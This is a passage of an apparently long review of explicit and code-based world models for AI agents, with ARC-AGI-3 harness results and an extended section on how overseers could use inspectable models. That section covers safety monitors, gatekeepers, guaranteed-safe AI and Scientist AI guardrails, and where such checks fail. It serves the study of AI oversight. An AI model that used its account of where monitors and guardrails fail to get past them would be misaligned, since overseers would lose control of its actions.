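Rodionov ran each version once on every game, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, followed in brackets by the weighted number of tokens used across all 25 games, in millions. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads as 1/6, and each token it rereads from a cache as 1/60, based on their relative prices.

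| Model and effort | Text | Program | Program with simplification | Program with simplification and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

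The program alone scored up to 7.7 points lower than text in three of the four settings. Rodionov's explanation is that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The program alone didn't consistently use more tokens than text.

Simplification raised the program version's score by 3 to 8 points in three settings and lowered it by 3 points in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. This is some evidence that shorter world models are more useful, but the prompts set no numerical length target, and the study measured how well the agents played, not how accurately their world models predicted the game. Rodionov suggests that repeated rewriting can hurt an agent that hasn't yet formed a stable idea of the game.

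The verification version came first in every setting, beating text by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8 and 2.3 points. If the four versions were equally good, the same one would come first all four times in only 1 of 64 such studies. So the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the last row, the verification version scored 4.8 on a game where the simplification version scored 100. That one game lowered the verification version's average by almost 4 points, more than its 2.3-point lead over text.

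We also can't attribute the advantage to replay verification alone, because this version included the fixed structure, the templates and the other tools too.

Using a better model made more difference than any of these choices. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at the same effort added 18 to 32 points, depending on the version. More reasoning effort was also a better use of tokens than verification. With GPT-5.5, the text version scored 72.5 at extra-high effort, while the verification version scored 65.6 at high effort and cost three times as much.

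### Stronger models gain less from a program

Rodionov then tested the text and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using an updated harness.

| Effort | Version | Score | Levels unfinished | Actions | Token cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Text | 92.3 | 5 | – | 32 |
| Extra high | Verification | 99.0 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Maximum | Text | 96.0 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.8 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

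At maximum effort, the text version finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human total of 17,135, so the agent didn't need to maintain a program to finish these games. The verification version, which maintained one, took 23% fewer actions than the text version but used 3.4 times as many tokens.

These results don't show a steady decline in the value of writing the world model as code, because the lead of 6.6 points at extra-high effort is larger than GPT-5.5's lead at the same effort. Scores this close to 100 also leave little room for any lead.

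Lehmann and colleagues provide better evidence of the trend. Their harness, Tycho, has versions that differ in whether and how the agent uses a code world model. In one, the agent has no world-model program but can still run Python. In another, the agent can choose to write a program itself. In the "on request" version, it can ask a separate builder agent to write one. In the "automatic repair" version, the harness calls the builder at the start of each level and whenever the program fails replay verification.

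The table gives average scores on the 25 public games and the total cost of playing them at list prices. Lehmann and colleagues ran each version once with Claude Opus 4.8 in July and three times with each of the newer models in November, after revising the harness.

| Model | No program | Agent may write one | On request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.1 ($6,110) | 85.4 ($7,660) | 88.5 ($6,510) | 83.1 ($9,020) |
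| GPT-6.2 Sol | 99.0 ($26) | 100 ($35) | 100 ($91) | 100 ($164) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 ($49) | 100 ($62) | 100 ($161) | 100 ($335) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.9 ($142) | 98.7 ($146) | 98.7 ($134) | 99.8 ($460) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.8 ($164) | 100 ($158) | 100 ($160) | 100 ($449) |

With Opus 4.8, the on-request version scored 9.4 points higher than the version with no program, the only lead that clearly exceeds the variation between games. The newer models have almost no room to improve their scores, so the versions have to be compared on the number of actions they take and how much they cost.

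Of these versions, automatic repair comes closest to a rule that an agent must always keep an accurate program. Compared with no program, it reduced actions by about 4–6% for the GPT models and 6–14% for the Claude models, and it cost roughly three to seven times as much. A looser rule would be far cheaper. When GPT-6.2 Sol wrote its own program, it added $9 to the total cost of all 25 games. The Claude models hardly ever wrote a world-model program unless the harness set it up, so their first three columns are effectively repeats of the same test.

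Perfect public scores have also become cheaper. Tycho with Opus 5 first got one in July, for about $2,990. In November, one GPT-6.2 Sol run matched it for about $31. The model and harness both changed, so the saving can't be attributed to either alone.

### An accurate program can still mislead

In the July study, the version with automatic repair produced the most accurate programs but had the lowest score of the three versions. When its programs ran, they correctly predicted 88% of the screens they were tested on, compared with 14–16% for the programs in the other two versions.

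For example, in one game the on-request agent had a program that reproduced the recorded moves exactly, but the agent had never finished a level and didn't know the goal. It guessed several goals from symbols on the screen and used the program to plan a route to each one. The routes worked, but the goals were wrong, and the agent took 314 actions without finishing a level. Replay verification couldn't catch the mistake because the record contained no win to compare with. The automatic-repair agent also had a program and finished all eight levels of the same game, so having a program wasn't in itself the problem.

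Strict enforcement can also backfire. In *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), the agent has to predict each action's result with its own program. If the real result differs, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and returns the mismatch to the agent. If the program crashes or predicts nothing, the action goes ahead with a warning.

During development, Wu added stricter controls, including forced restarts. The average score with Claude Opus 5 fell from 97.8 to 94.0, and the score on one game fell from 82 to 14. This was partly because of a bug that made two of the controls block each other, which left the agent stuck. After Wu relaxed some controls and fixed other faults, the system reached 100 for about $778. These scores come from replaying finished solutions after practice on the same games, so they don't measure how well the agent learns a new game. But they suggest that when a requirement makes an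 agent less capable, some of the loss comes from how engineers implement it.

### The program or the record?

The best-known result for code world models on the public games is probably the 98.98 scored by Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness. Its agent follows much the same procedure as WorldCoder. Lehmann and colleagues explain that Opus 4.8 played every game, Claude Fable 5 replayed those with scores below 80, and the harness kept the better attempt. This can only raise the score, so 98.98 isn't comparable with a single run.

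Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close with a much simpler design in *PRO-LONG*. They gave a coding agent a log of every screen and action and let it search the log with code, but didn't ask it for a world model.

| Model and limit per game | Log only | Required code world model | Token savings with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 500 actions, one run | 41.2 | 45.1 (Rodionov's first agent) | 5.8 times fewer |
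| Fable 5, 500 actions, better of two runs | 82.1 | 84.4 (Schema, with Opus 4.8) | 4.2 times fewer |

Without the log, the same GPT-5.5 agent scored 24.0. Keeping an exact record therefore seems to account for much of these harnesses' gain, and requiring a program seems to add another 2 to 4 points. This comparison is rougher than Rodionov's because the harnesses also differ in other ways.

After every call to the model, Fox and colleagues also deleted all the files the agent had written, including any saved simulator. This hardly changed the score, which was 40.7. Being able to run code mattered much more. The agent scored 27.2 with only tools for reading and searching the log, and adding Python raised this to 38.3.

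Simulators can still help. Fox and colleagues' agent sometimes wrote one without being asked. In a maze game where each move shifts two blocks at once, it used its simulator to find routes of more than 50 actions, and it scored 100 in all five runs. The agent without a log averaged 34.2 on that game. An agent that decides for itself whether to write a simulator can skip that work in games that don't need one, but an overseer may then have no program to inspect.

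Cost comparisons between teams' systems are less reliable than cost ratios within one study, such as the 1.8 to 3.4 times that Rodionov measured between text and verification. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported cost of $400 for the Rodionov agent that scored 99.0, but Lehmann and colleagues price the tokens of that run at about $2,700. Rodionov's early tests suggest that someone paying for each request could spend about five times as much again, because the provider would reuse less of the earlier text from its cache.

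### What the hidden games leave open

All the comparisons of agents with and without a required program used the 25 public games. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after those games came out, and the models in Lehmann and colleagues' November study are newer still. If a model's training data included information about a game, the model has less need for a program to work out the rules, so these studies could understate the benefits of code in a new environment. They could also understate the drawbacks, if prior exposure to a game makes it easier for a model to write a correct program.

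GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the semi-private set with the provider adapter, so writing a world model as code can now hardly improve the strongest models' scores on the hidden games. Requiring them to write one could still lower that score or raise the cost, but no published result tests this.

Smaller models have more room to improve. ARC Prize runs a competition in which agents play hidden games offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with The Duck, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, ARC Prize reports. Tufa Labs also won the final competition with 72.56%, but the grand prize remains unclaimed.

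Another leading entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) credits the result to many design and training choices together, so we can't tell how many of those points came from writing the rules down.

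## What would explicit models cost where nobody can write down the law?

Nobody knows an exact law for most of what an agent deals with, such as customers, markets, photographs and the organisation it works for. People still write explicit models of some of these things, and how much accuracy they lose depends mostly on the inputs. When the inputs are a few meaningful quantities that people have already measured, a short formula often predicts nearly as well as a black-box model and can do much better in new conditions. No readable model comes close to a neural network when the input is raw images or text.

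Using an explicit model also means turning what an agent perceives into named variables, losing the details that the model leaves out, and writing and maintaining the model. AI is making the writing much easier, but working out what to write is still hard.

### What is a gamble worth?

The best controlled evidence is Andrews and colleagues' study of gambles. It used data from 14 earlier papers, in which people in 44 groups named the sure amount of money they considered as good as each gamble.

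The simpler of the two economic formulas is expected utility. For gambles without losses, it amounts to roughly

(sure amount)^a = p × (larger prize)^a + (1 − p) × (smaller prize)^a

where p is the chance of the larger prize and a is a constant fitted to the data. The other formula, cumulative prospect theory, also replaces p with a weight:

w(p) = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, for instance, people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 6%.

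Andrews and colleagues use an invented example to show why a formula might transfer better. Suppose the only training data are that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this if the utility of $x is about x^0.58. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, learns to predict $3. Now suppose people value a new gamble, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. The formula predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst possible outcome. If a new group of people instead valued the old gamble at $4, both models would predict $3 and be equally wrong.

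For the real data, the researchers fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 possible pairs. Their main measure was

normalised transfer error = error on the new group ÷ lowest error that any of the models gets when fitted to the new group itself

A score of 1 means nothing was lost by using another group's data. The ranges mentioned earlier, up to 2.62 for prospect theory and up to 6.42 for the random forest, cover the middle 90% of scores. If the next group comes from the same population of groups, its score should have at least an 81% chance of falling within the given range. *Computational Methods in Economics* (Chaofeng Wu, 2026), a dissertation that includes a later version of the study, raises this minimum to 86% with a tighter proof.

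Another measure is a model's error on the new group divided by its error after it is refitted to that group. Refitting reduced the black boxes' error by a much larger factor than the formulas' error, so someone who relies on a black box has more reason to pay for new data.

Much of the difference came from narrow training data. In three groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the random forest trained on one of these groups, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when it trained on any other group. The three narrow groups account for 7% of the pairs, so they probably explain many of the random forest's worst 5% of scores. Training on three groups at once also reduced the formulas' advantage.

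The dissertation also reports a sharper test on 24 gambles that people in 30 countries had valued. The formulas did far better than the black boxes when each model trained on the answers to one gamble and predicted the answers to others. A black box can hardly learn how prizes affect value from a single gamble, but the result was similar after training on three or five.

These results are good evidence for formulas that relate one case to another. They are weaker evidence for simplicity, because prospect theory's four constants let it fit many patterns. The formulas also draw on decades of research on this kind of choice, and neither black box was a neural network. Wu mentions one similar result outside the laboratory, from a 2019 study by Gechter and colleagues. In that study, structured economic models produced better recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer programmes in new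 places.

### A network trained on 160 experiments

Black-box models look better when they are trained on more varied data. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages.

The most ambitious example is Centaur, introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Its developers fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The language model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to heise online's *Study*. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did, and it generalized to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely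 new kinds of task.

This is consistent with the study of gambles. In its main test, each black box learned from a single group of people, while Centaur learned from 160 experiments as well as its language model's training text. Varied training data seems to partly substitute for a formula's structure, much as neural weather models can forecast record heat in one place after training on similar heat elsewhere.

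Critics have found cases where Centaur doesn't behave like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually manage about seven. It also gave reaction times of a millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an order to give the same answer every time, but on some tasks Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it had partly learned which answers are common in such experiments, without using the instructions.

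The digit test is a clear failure outside the data, and a very short explicit rule, "people remember about seven digits", would do better. But that rule covers only one task, and nobody has a comparable rule for each of the 160 experiments.

A network like Centaur can also help people find an explicit model. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested an either-or rule that switched between counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. Centaur's developers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule got wrong. In these cases, people had sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies gave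 a readable model that predicted choices about as well as Centaur. However, the experiment already came with a short list of meaningful variables.

Theory can also help a neural network without making it readable. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a network that trains first on artificial data from an economic model of option prices and then on real prices. The network predicted substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. Someone who wanted to be able to read how a price is set would have to use the economic model alone and give up that improvement.

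### The same day last week

For sales, electricity use or web traffic, one of the simplest explicit models is the seasonal rule:

next Tuesday's value = last Tuesday's value

A rule that predicts each day's sales will match those of the same day last week has no constants to fit. If a shop's Tuesday sales fall permanently from 200 to 50, the rule is wrong for one Tuesday and right the next. Many forecasters use it as a baseline that more complicated methods should beat.

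Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on many series that can then forecast new ones without retraining. GIFT-Eval, a benchmark Salesforce researchers introduced in 2024, covers 23 datasets and divides each model's error by the seasonal rule's error. By late 2025, the best of these networks scored about 0.7, so their errors were roughly 30% smaller than the rule's.

That is a substantial disadvantage for anyone restricted to the simplest rule, but it overstates the disadvantage of explicit models in general. Statisticians have better methods that are still readable, such as ones that include a trend. The benchmark mostly tests ordinary continuations of a series and doesn't isolate sudden changes, so it can't show which kind of model copes with them better. A network that reads recent values can adapt to a shop's new sales level too.

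### Tables and photographs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that readable models need not be less accurate. If data are noisy, many models will predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person

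- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

On data from Florida, this was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used. Each was right only about two-thirds of the time, and it is easier for two methods to tie when the outcome is so hard to predict.

The gambles give a more detailed measure of the trade-off. The table shows each formula's error relative to the random forest's when training and test data came from the same group of people, averaged over the 44 groups.

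| Formula | Constants fitted | Error relative to the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 1.21 |
| Prospect theory, adjusting only the value of money | 2 | 1.22 |
| Prospect theory, adjusting only probabilities | 1 | 1.12 |
| Prospect theory, adjusting only probabilities | 2 | 1.08 |
| Full prospect theory | 4 | 1.06 |

The full formula therefore loses 6% in accuracy on familiar data, which seems acceptable because it avoids much larger errors on new gambles. Choosing the right idea mattered more than the number of constants, since one constant for how people treat probabilities helped more than two for how they value money.

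Rudin's claim holds up well for data like these, where each column of a table already means something, but it has not held for images. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The winning neural network was wrong about 15% of the time, and the best entry that relied on hand-designed image features was wrong about 26%. Those features weren't easy to read either, so a readable set of rules would presumably have done even worse. The difference is larger still for language, since nobody has written a readable program that can answer general questions as language models do.

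For images, Rudin proposed a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of known examples. This makes one step of the prediction easier to check, because a person can look at the matched parts and judge whether they make sense. But a neural network still computes how similar the parts are, so this isn't an explicit model in the sense used here.

### Turning pixels into variables

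Someone has already chosen and measured the variables in a table, but an agent with a camera has to do this itself. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, none of them labelled "door" or "locked". An explicit model of doors therefore needs another system, nearly always a neural network, to find the door and determine its state.

The explicit model can then fail because the facts it receives are wrong. Suppose it needs 20 facts about a scene, and the network gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 are right in only 82% of scenes. In the other 18%, even perfect rules start from a false description. Researchers often avoid this problem by supplying the facts themselves, as Khan and colleagues did when they rebuilt the game Crafter to list its objects as text.

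The conditions in which people hope an explicit model will help can also be hard for the neural network that supplies its inputs. A rule about braking distances holds in fog, but a network trained on clear days may not detect the car ahead. An explicit rule therefore moves part of the extrapolation problem to the perception network.

Choosing variables also means leaving things out. We can write the cost of this as

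cost of omission = lowest possible error using the named variables − lowest possible error using everything observed

On familiar data, ignoring information can't improve the best possible prediction. For example, a model of a software team might include only its backlog, its bugs and the number of engineers. If the tone of the team's messages also helps predict who will leave, improving the equations for those three variables won't recover that information.

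Leaving a variable out of a model can help in new conditions. With the handwritten digits whose colours matched the answer, a model that ignored colour would have lost a useful cue in training but been safer once the colours changed. So the people who choose the variables are also guessing which patterns will last. For a physical system they can often work this out from theory, but for a company or a market the guess is much less certain.

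### Slower decisions

An agent that plans with a world model has to simulate its options. Five possible actions at each of ten steps make nearly 9.8 million sequences. A program that simulates 10,000 sequences per second would need about 16 minutes to try them all. A network trained to choose actions directly runs once per action.

Most of that delay comes from planning, and an agent with a neural world model would have to do the same search. An explicit program may be faster at each step, since a few lines of arithmetic take less computation than a large network. Good planners also skip most action sequences.

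In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, maintaining and checking a program roughly doubled or tripled the computing bill in most comparisons. The agent also has to stop and rewrite its program when a prediction fails, a delay specific to explicit models. A game waits during the rewrite, but a customer or a moving car may not. The agent could act on a neural model in the meantime, but it would then be making decisions without an explicit model in the situations that surprised it.

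### Who would write it?

Labour may be the largest cost. Hundreds of people have worked on ECMWF's forecasting system over several decades, and they started with known laws of physics. Nobody could pay for a similar effort on every business process an agent might encounter.

Supporters of readable world models expect that large networks have already learned most of the structure, and that software could translate it into a readable program with modest extra computing. Sceptics reply that expert time is the scarce resource. As long as people have to do much of the translation, they argue, a developer gets more capability by putting the same effort into a larger network, and readable models fall behind. They think the approach will become practical only once AI can do nearly all of the work.

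In software, AI can already do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, with the one for the operating system kernel seL4 taking 20 person-years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the new proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library.

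A similar change has happened in mathematics. A community project to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024 and was expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proofs suit language models well because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. If the model writes nonsense, it can just try again. Nobody needs to read the 180 million lines, as long as people understand the statement they prove.

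That statement is narrower than "this software is safe". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

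Within those limits, each proof covers all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size. This is possible because the compiled code and the processor's published instructions determine what the program does, so a person can write down the complete rules before the proof begins.

Markets and organisations don't come with such rules. An AI model can write a program that describes them, but the program can only be checked against recorded events, and a wrong program can match those. In the simulated software team that Schwoebel and colleagues used, a larger language model didn't help, because the records contained little evidence of the rule for bugs. Making programs easier to write would have produced more candidate rules, but choosing between them required better evidence.

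Even when the system is a computer, describing it can be the hard part. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that x86 processors are notably harder to model than RISC-V ones, which are much less common in practice. The project used AI models guided by human experts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what to prove and choosing the right model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

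This bottleneck would be worse for an explicit model of a business. Someone has to decide what counts as a loyal customer or a finished project, and two departments may give different answers. AI can propose definitions, test which ones predict well and rewrite the model when they stop working. It can do much of this without human labour, but it can't prove the definitions are right.

Maintenance is different as well. A proof about a library remains valid until someone changes the code, the compiler or the processor, but a model of customers can become wrong because a competitor lowers its prices or because customers respond to decisions the company made with the model.

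## What could an overseer do with an agent's inspectable world model?

An overseer who can read and run an agent's world model can test a plan before the agent carries it out and correct the model where it is wrong. If something goes badly, the overseer can check whether the agent predicted it, which helps tell a mistaken belief from a bad goal. The overseer can also compare predictions with events as they happen and sometimes prove that no plan will cross a limit. These uses assume that people understand the model and that the agent acts on it. Even then, the checks can miss dangers that the model leaves out.

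Engineers already use such checks on systems whose rules they know. For general AI agents, nearly all the proposals are still plans.

### A tank with a limit of 8 bar

Suppose an agent controls the outlet valve of a tank that gas keeps flowing into. Its world model contains this rule, with pressure in bar:

pressure afterwards = pressure now + 0.5 × (minutes with the valve shut)

The tank is at 6 bar and its limit is 8. The agent plans to shut the valve for five minutes so that a technician can replace a part. Under the model's rule, pressure rises by 0.5 bar per minute while the valve is shut. The overseer, who could be a person or a simple program, calculates that the pressure would reach 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 bar and rejects the plan. The overseer can also use the rule to correct the plan, by calculating that the valve can stay shut for at most (8 − 6) ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes.

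The agent then proposes three minutes. The rule predicts 7.5 bar, so the overseer approves. But the model omits the tank's second inlet, which is open today and adds another 0.4 bar a minute.

| Valve shut for | Predicted pressure | Overseer's decision | Actual pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8.5 bar | Reject | 10.5 bar (if carried out) |
| 3 minutes | 7.5 bar | Approve | 8.7 bar |
| 2 minutes | 7.0 bar | Approve | 7.8 bar |

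The overseer applied the rule correctly. Replay verification wouldn't have helped if the second inlet had been closed throughout the agent's records. An engineer who reads the rule might notice that it omits the second inlet, but only if they already knew the inlet existed. The omission would be much harder to notice in a neural network.

### Correcting a belief

Once somebody knows about the second inlet, the correction takes one line:

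rise per minute = 0.5 + (0.4 if the second inlet is open)

Every later plan for the tank can then use the corrected rule. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for world models generally. When its surroundings change, an agent that learned ten tasks separately needs new data for each one, while an agent that plans all ten from one world model needs only a single correction, though it still has to plan again. For instance, telling a robot that the floor is slippery should make it more careful with every object in the room.

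They tested a version of this in a simple game on a 10 × 10 grid. The player has to fetch a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy, and scores between −1 and 1.5. The agent couldn't practise in the test games. Instead, it simulated a plan with its world model, showed the plan to a simulated expert and learned from the expert's advice. One agent's world model also took as input a short description of each character, such as "the plane fleeing from you has the classified report". The table gives the average scores on the hardest games, where the characters appeared in new combinations and behaved in new ways.

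| Expert's advice | World model without descriptions | World model with descriptions | Same, with descriptions perfectly parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good moves for each situation in the plan | −0.21 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| A good plan to replace the agent's own | −0.30 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| A weaker plan to replace the agent's own | −0.33 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

This is good evidence that correcting a world model in words can help an agent in a new situation. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because no people took part and the descriptions were always true. The world model was also neural, so a person could change it with a sentence but couldn't read the result. On the hardest games, only about 70% of the rewards and penalties it predicted were right, so a reviewer would sometimes have approved a plan because of a false prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the game is far simpler than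 the real world and present the work as a first step.

### Raising an alarm and finding the cause

Even if nobody knows about the second inlet, the overseer can detect the model's error by comparing its predictions with the pressure gauge. One minute after the valve shuts, the model predicts 6.5 bar and the gauge reads 6.9. If the gauge is accurate to 0.1 bar, the overseer can conclude that the model is wrong and open the valve a little over a minute before the tank would reach 8 bar.

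*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules takes over. This works only if the error shows up early enough to act on, so it wouldn't help with a mistake whose first visible effect is an accident.

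A saved prediction is also useful after an accident. Suppose the agent shut the valve and the pressure reached 8.7 bar. If its model had predicted 7.5, the agent was probably mistaken about the tank, and a better model should prevent a repeat. If its model had predicted 8.7, the agent expected to break the limit and shut the valve anyway. The fault then lies in its goal or instructions, and correcting the model won't help. An overseer who saw only the agent's actions couldn't tell the two cases apart. However, the diagnosis is wrong if the agent planned with something other than the model it saved.

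### Proving that the limit holds

An overseer can sometimes prove something about all of an agent's plans at once, instead of checking them one at a time. Suppose a separate controller reads the gauge every minute and, if the pressure is 7.5 bar or more, opens the valve regardless of the agent's plan. According to the model, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute with the valve shut and falls with it open. A tank that reads below 7.5 bar will therefore still be below 8 at the next reading, and one that reads 7.5 or more will start to lose pressure. So a tank that starts below 7.5 bar never reaches 8.

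Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with guarantees of this kind. Their approach has three parts:

- The world model here consists of the two facts about how the pressure changes.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here the pressure must stay below 8 bar.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The AI can remain a black box, because the proof covers anything it might do. The world model doesn't have to be fully readable either, but Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Trained black-box simulators rank near the bottom, causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

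The second inlet also defeats this proof, which is valid but relies on a false assumption. With both inlets open, a tank just below 7.5 bar can reach almost 8.4 bar before the next reading.

One remedy is to assume less. If the engineer assumes only that the pressure never rises by more than 1 bar a minute, a controller that opens the valve at 7 bar keeps the tank below 8 whichever inlets are open, but the valve usually opens earlier than it needs to. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behavior, since they doubt that anyone can model people both readably and accurately. The verifier would have to check each plan against every way people might plausibly behave, and that set could be so wide that hardly any plan would pass.

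The main objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first of all, that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the tank model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong in any given minute, the lower bound is 94% for an hour but only 24% for a day. Someone also has to estimate that chance, which is hard when the error would come from an inlet nobody knows about.

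They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would need to predict the world well. This may be true, but the AI's own model could be a neural network that nobody can read. Their best reply is probably that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

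### What the UK programme is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's actions before they take effect.

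The programme has since cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the task. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The new director, Nora Ammann, who wrote the current plan, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the £18 million for that work had moved to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

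The first application is now cybersecurity. In 2025 the leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an earlier American programme, is a good precedent. Its verified software components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter.

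Software is the natural place to start because people can write down its rules. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. The plan includes tools that compare observations with the world model while a system runs. The programme ends in late 2027, and a gatekeeper for general-purpose agents is still a proposal.

People still have to check the specification and assumptions behind a proof, so part of the programme funds tools that help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For the tank, such a tool might test what happens if gas enters by another route.

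### Asking several theories at once

An overseer who suspects a model is incomplete could also consult several models, as Yoshua Bengio and others propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would generate many causal theories of the world and give more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. A neural network would then answer questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. The system would have no goals and take no actions beyond giving probabilities. Used as a guardrail, it would block an agent's action whenever the probability of harm exceeded a threshold.

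Suppose two theories fit the tank's records equally well, one with a single inlet and one with a second inlet that is now open. Only the second theory predicts that shutting the valve for three minutes will break the limit. If the second theory takes 5 more bits to write down than the first, it gets 1/32 of the first theory's weight, so the probability of harm is 1/33, or about 3%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the plan. If the difference is 7 bits instead, the probability falls to 1/129, or about 0.8%, and the plan goes through. So averaging over theories helps only if the system includes the dangerous theory and its preference for short theories doesn't make that theory's weight negligible.

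*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the agent it checks, which the 2025 proposal accepts. If a trustworthy AI of that level exists and costs about as much to run, why use the untrusted agent? The proposal answers that companies may build untrusted agents despite the risks, so guardrails will be needed anyway. This seems right, but it makes the guardrail a second-best option.

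A harder problem is that an AI's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer design meant to reduce this problem, a predictor that assigns probabilities to sentences. Its training data distinguish "an operator wrote that the tank has one inlet" from "the tank has one inlet", so that it learns to estimate what is true and not just what people say. It can also propose intermediate statements, estimate the probability of each and base its answer on them. A person can read those statements, though the network that produces the probabilities stays opaque. The paper acknowledges that the network might still have learned things it can't express in sentences.

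They also prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

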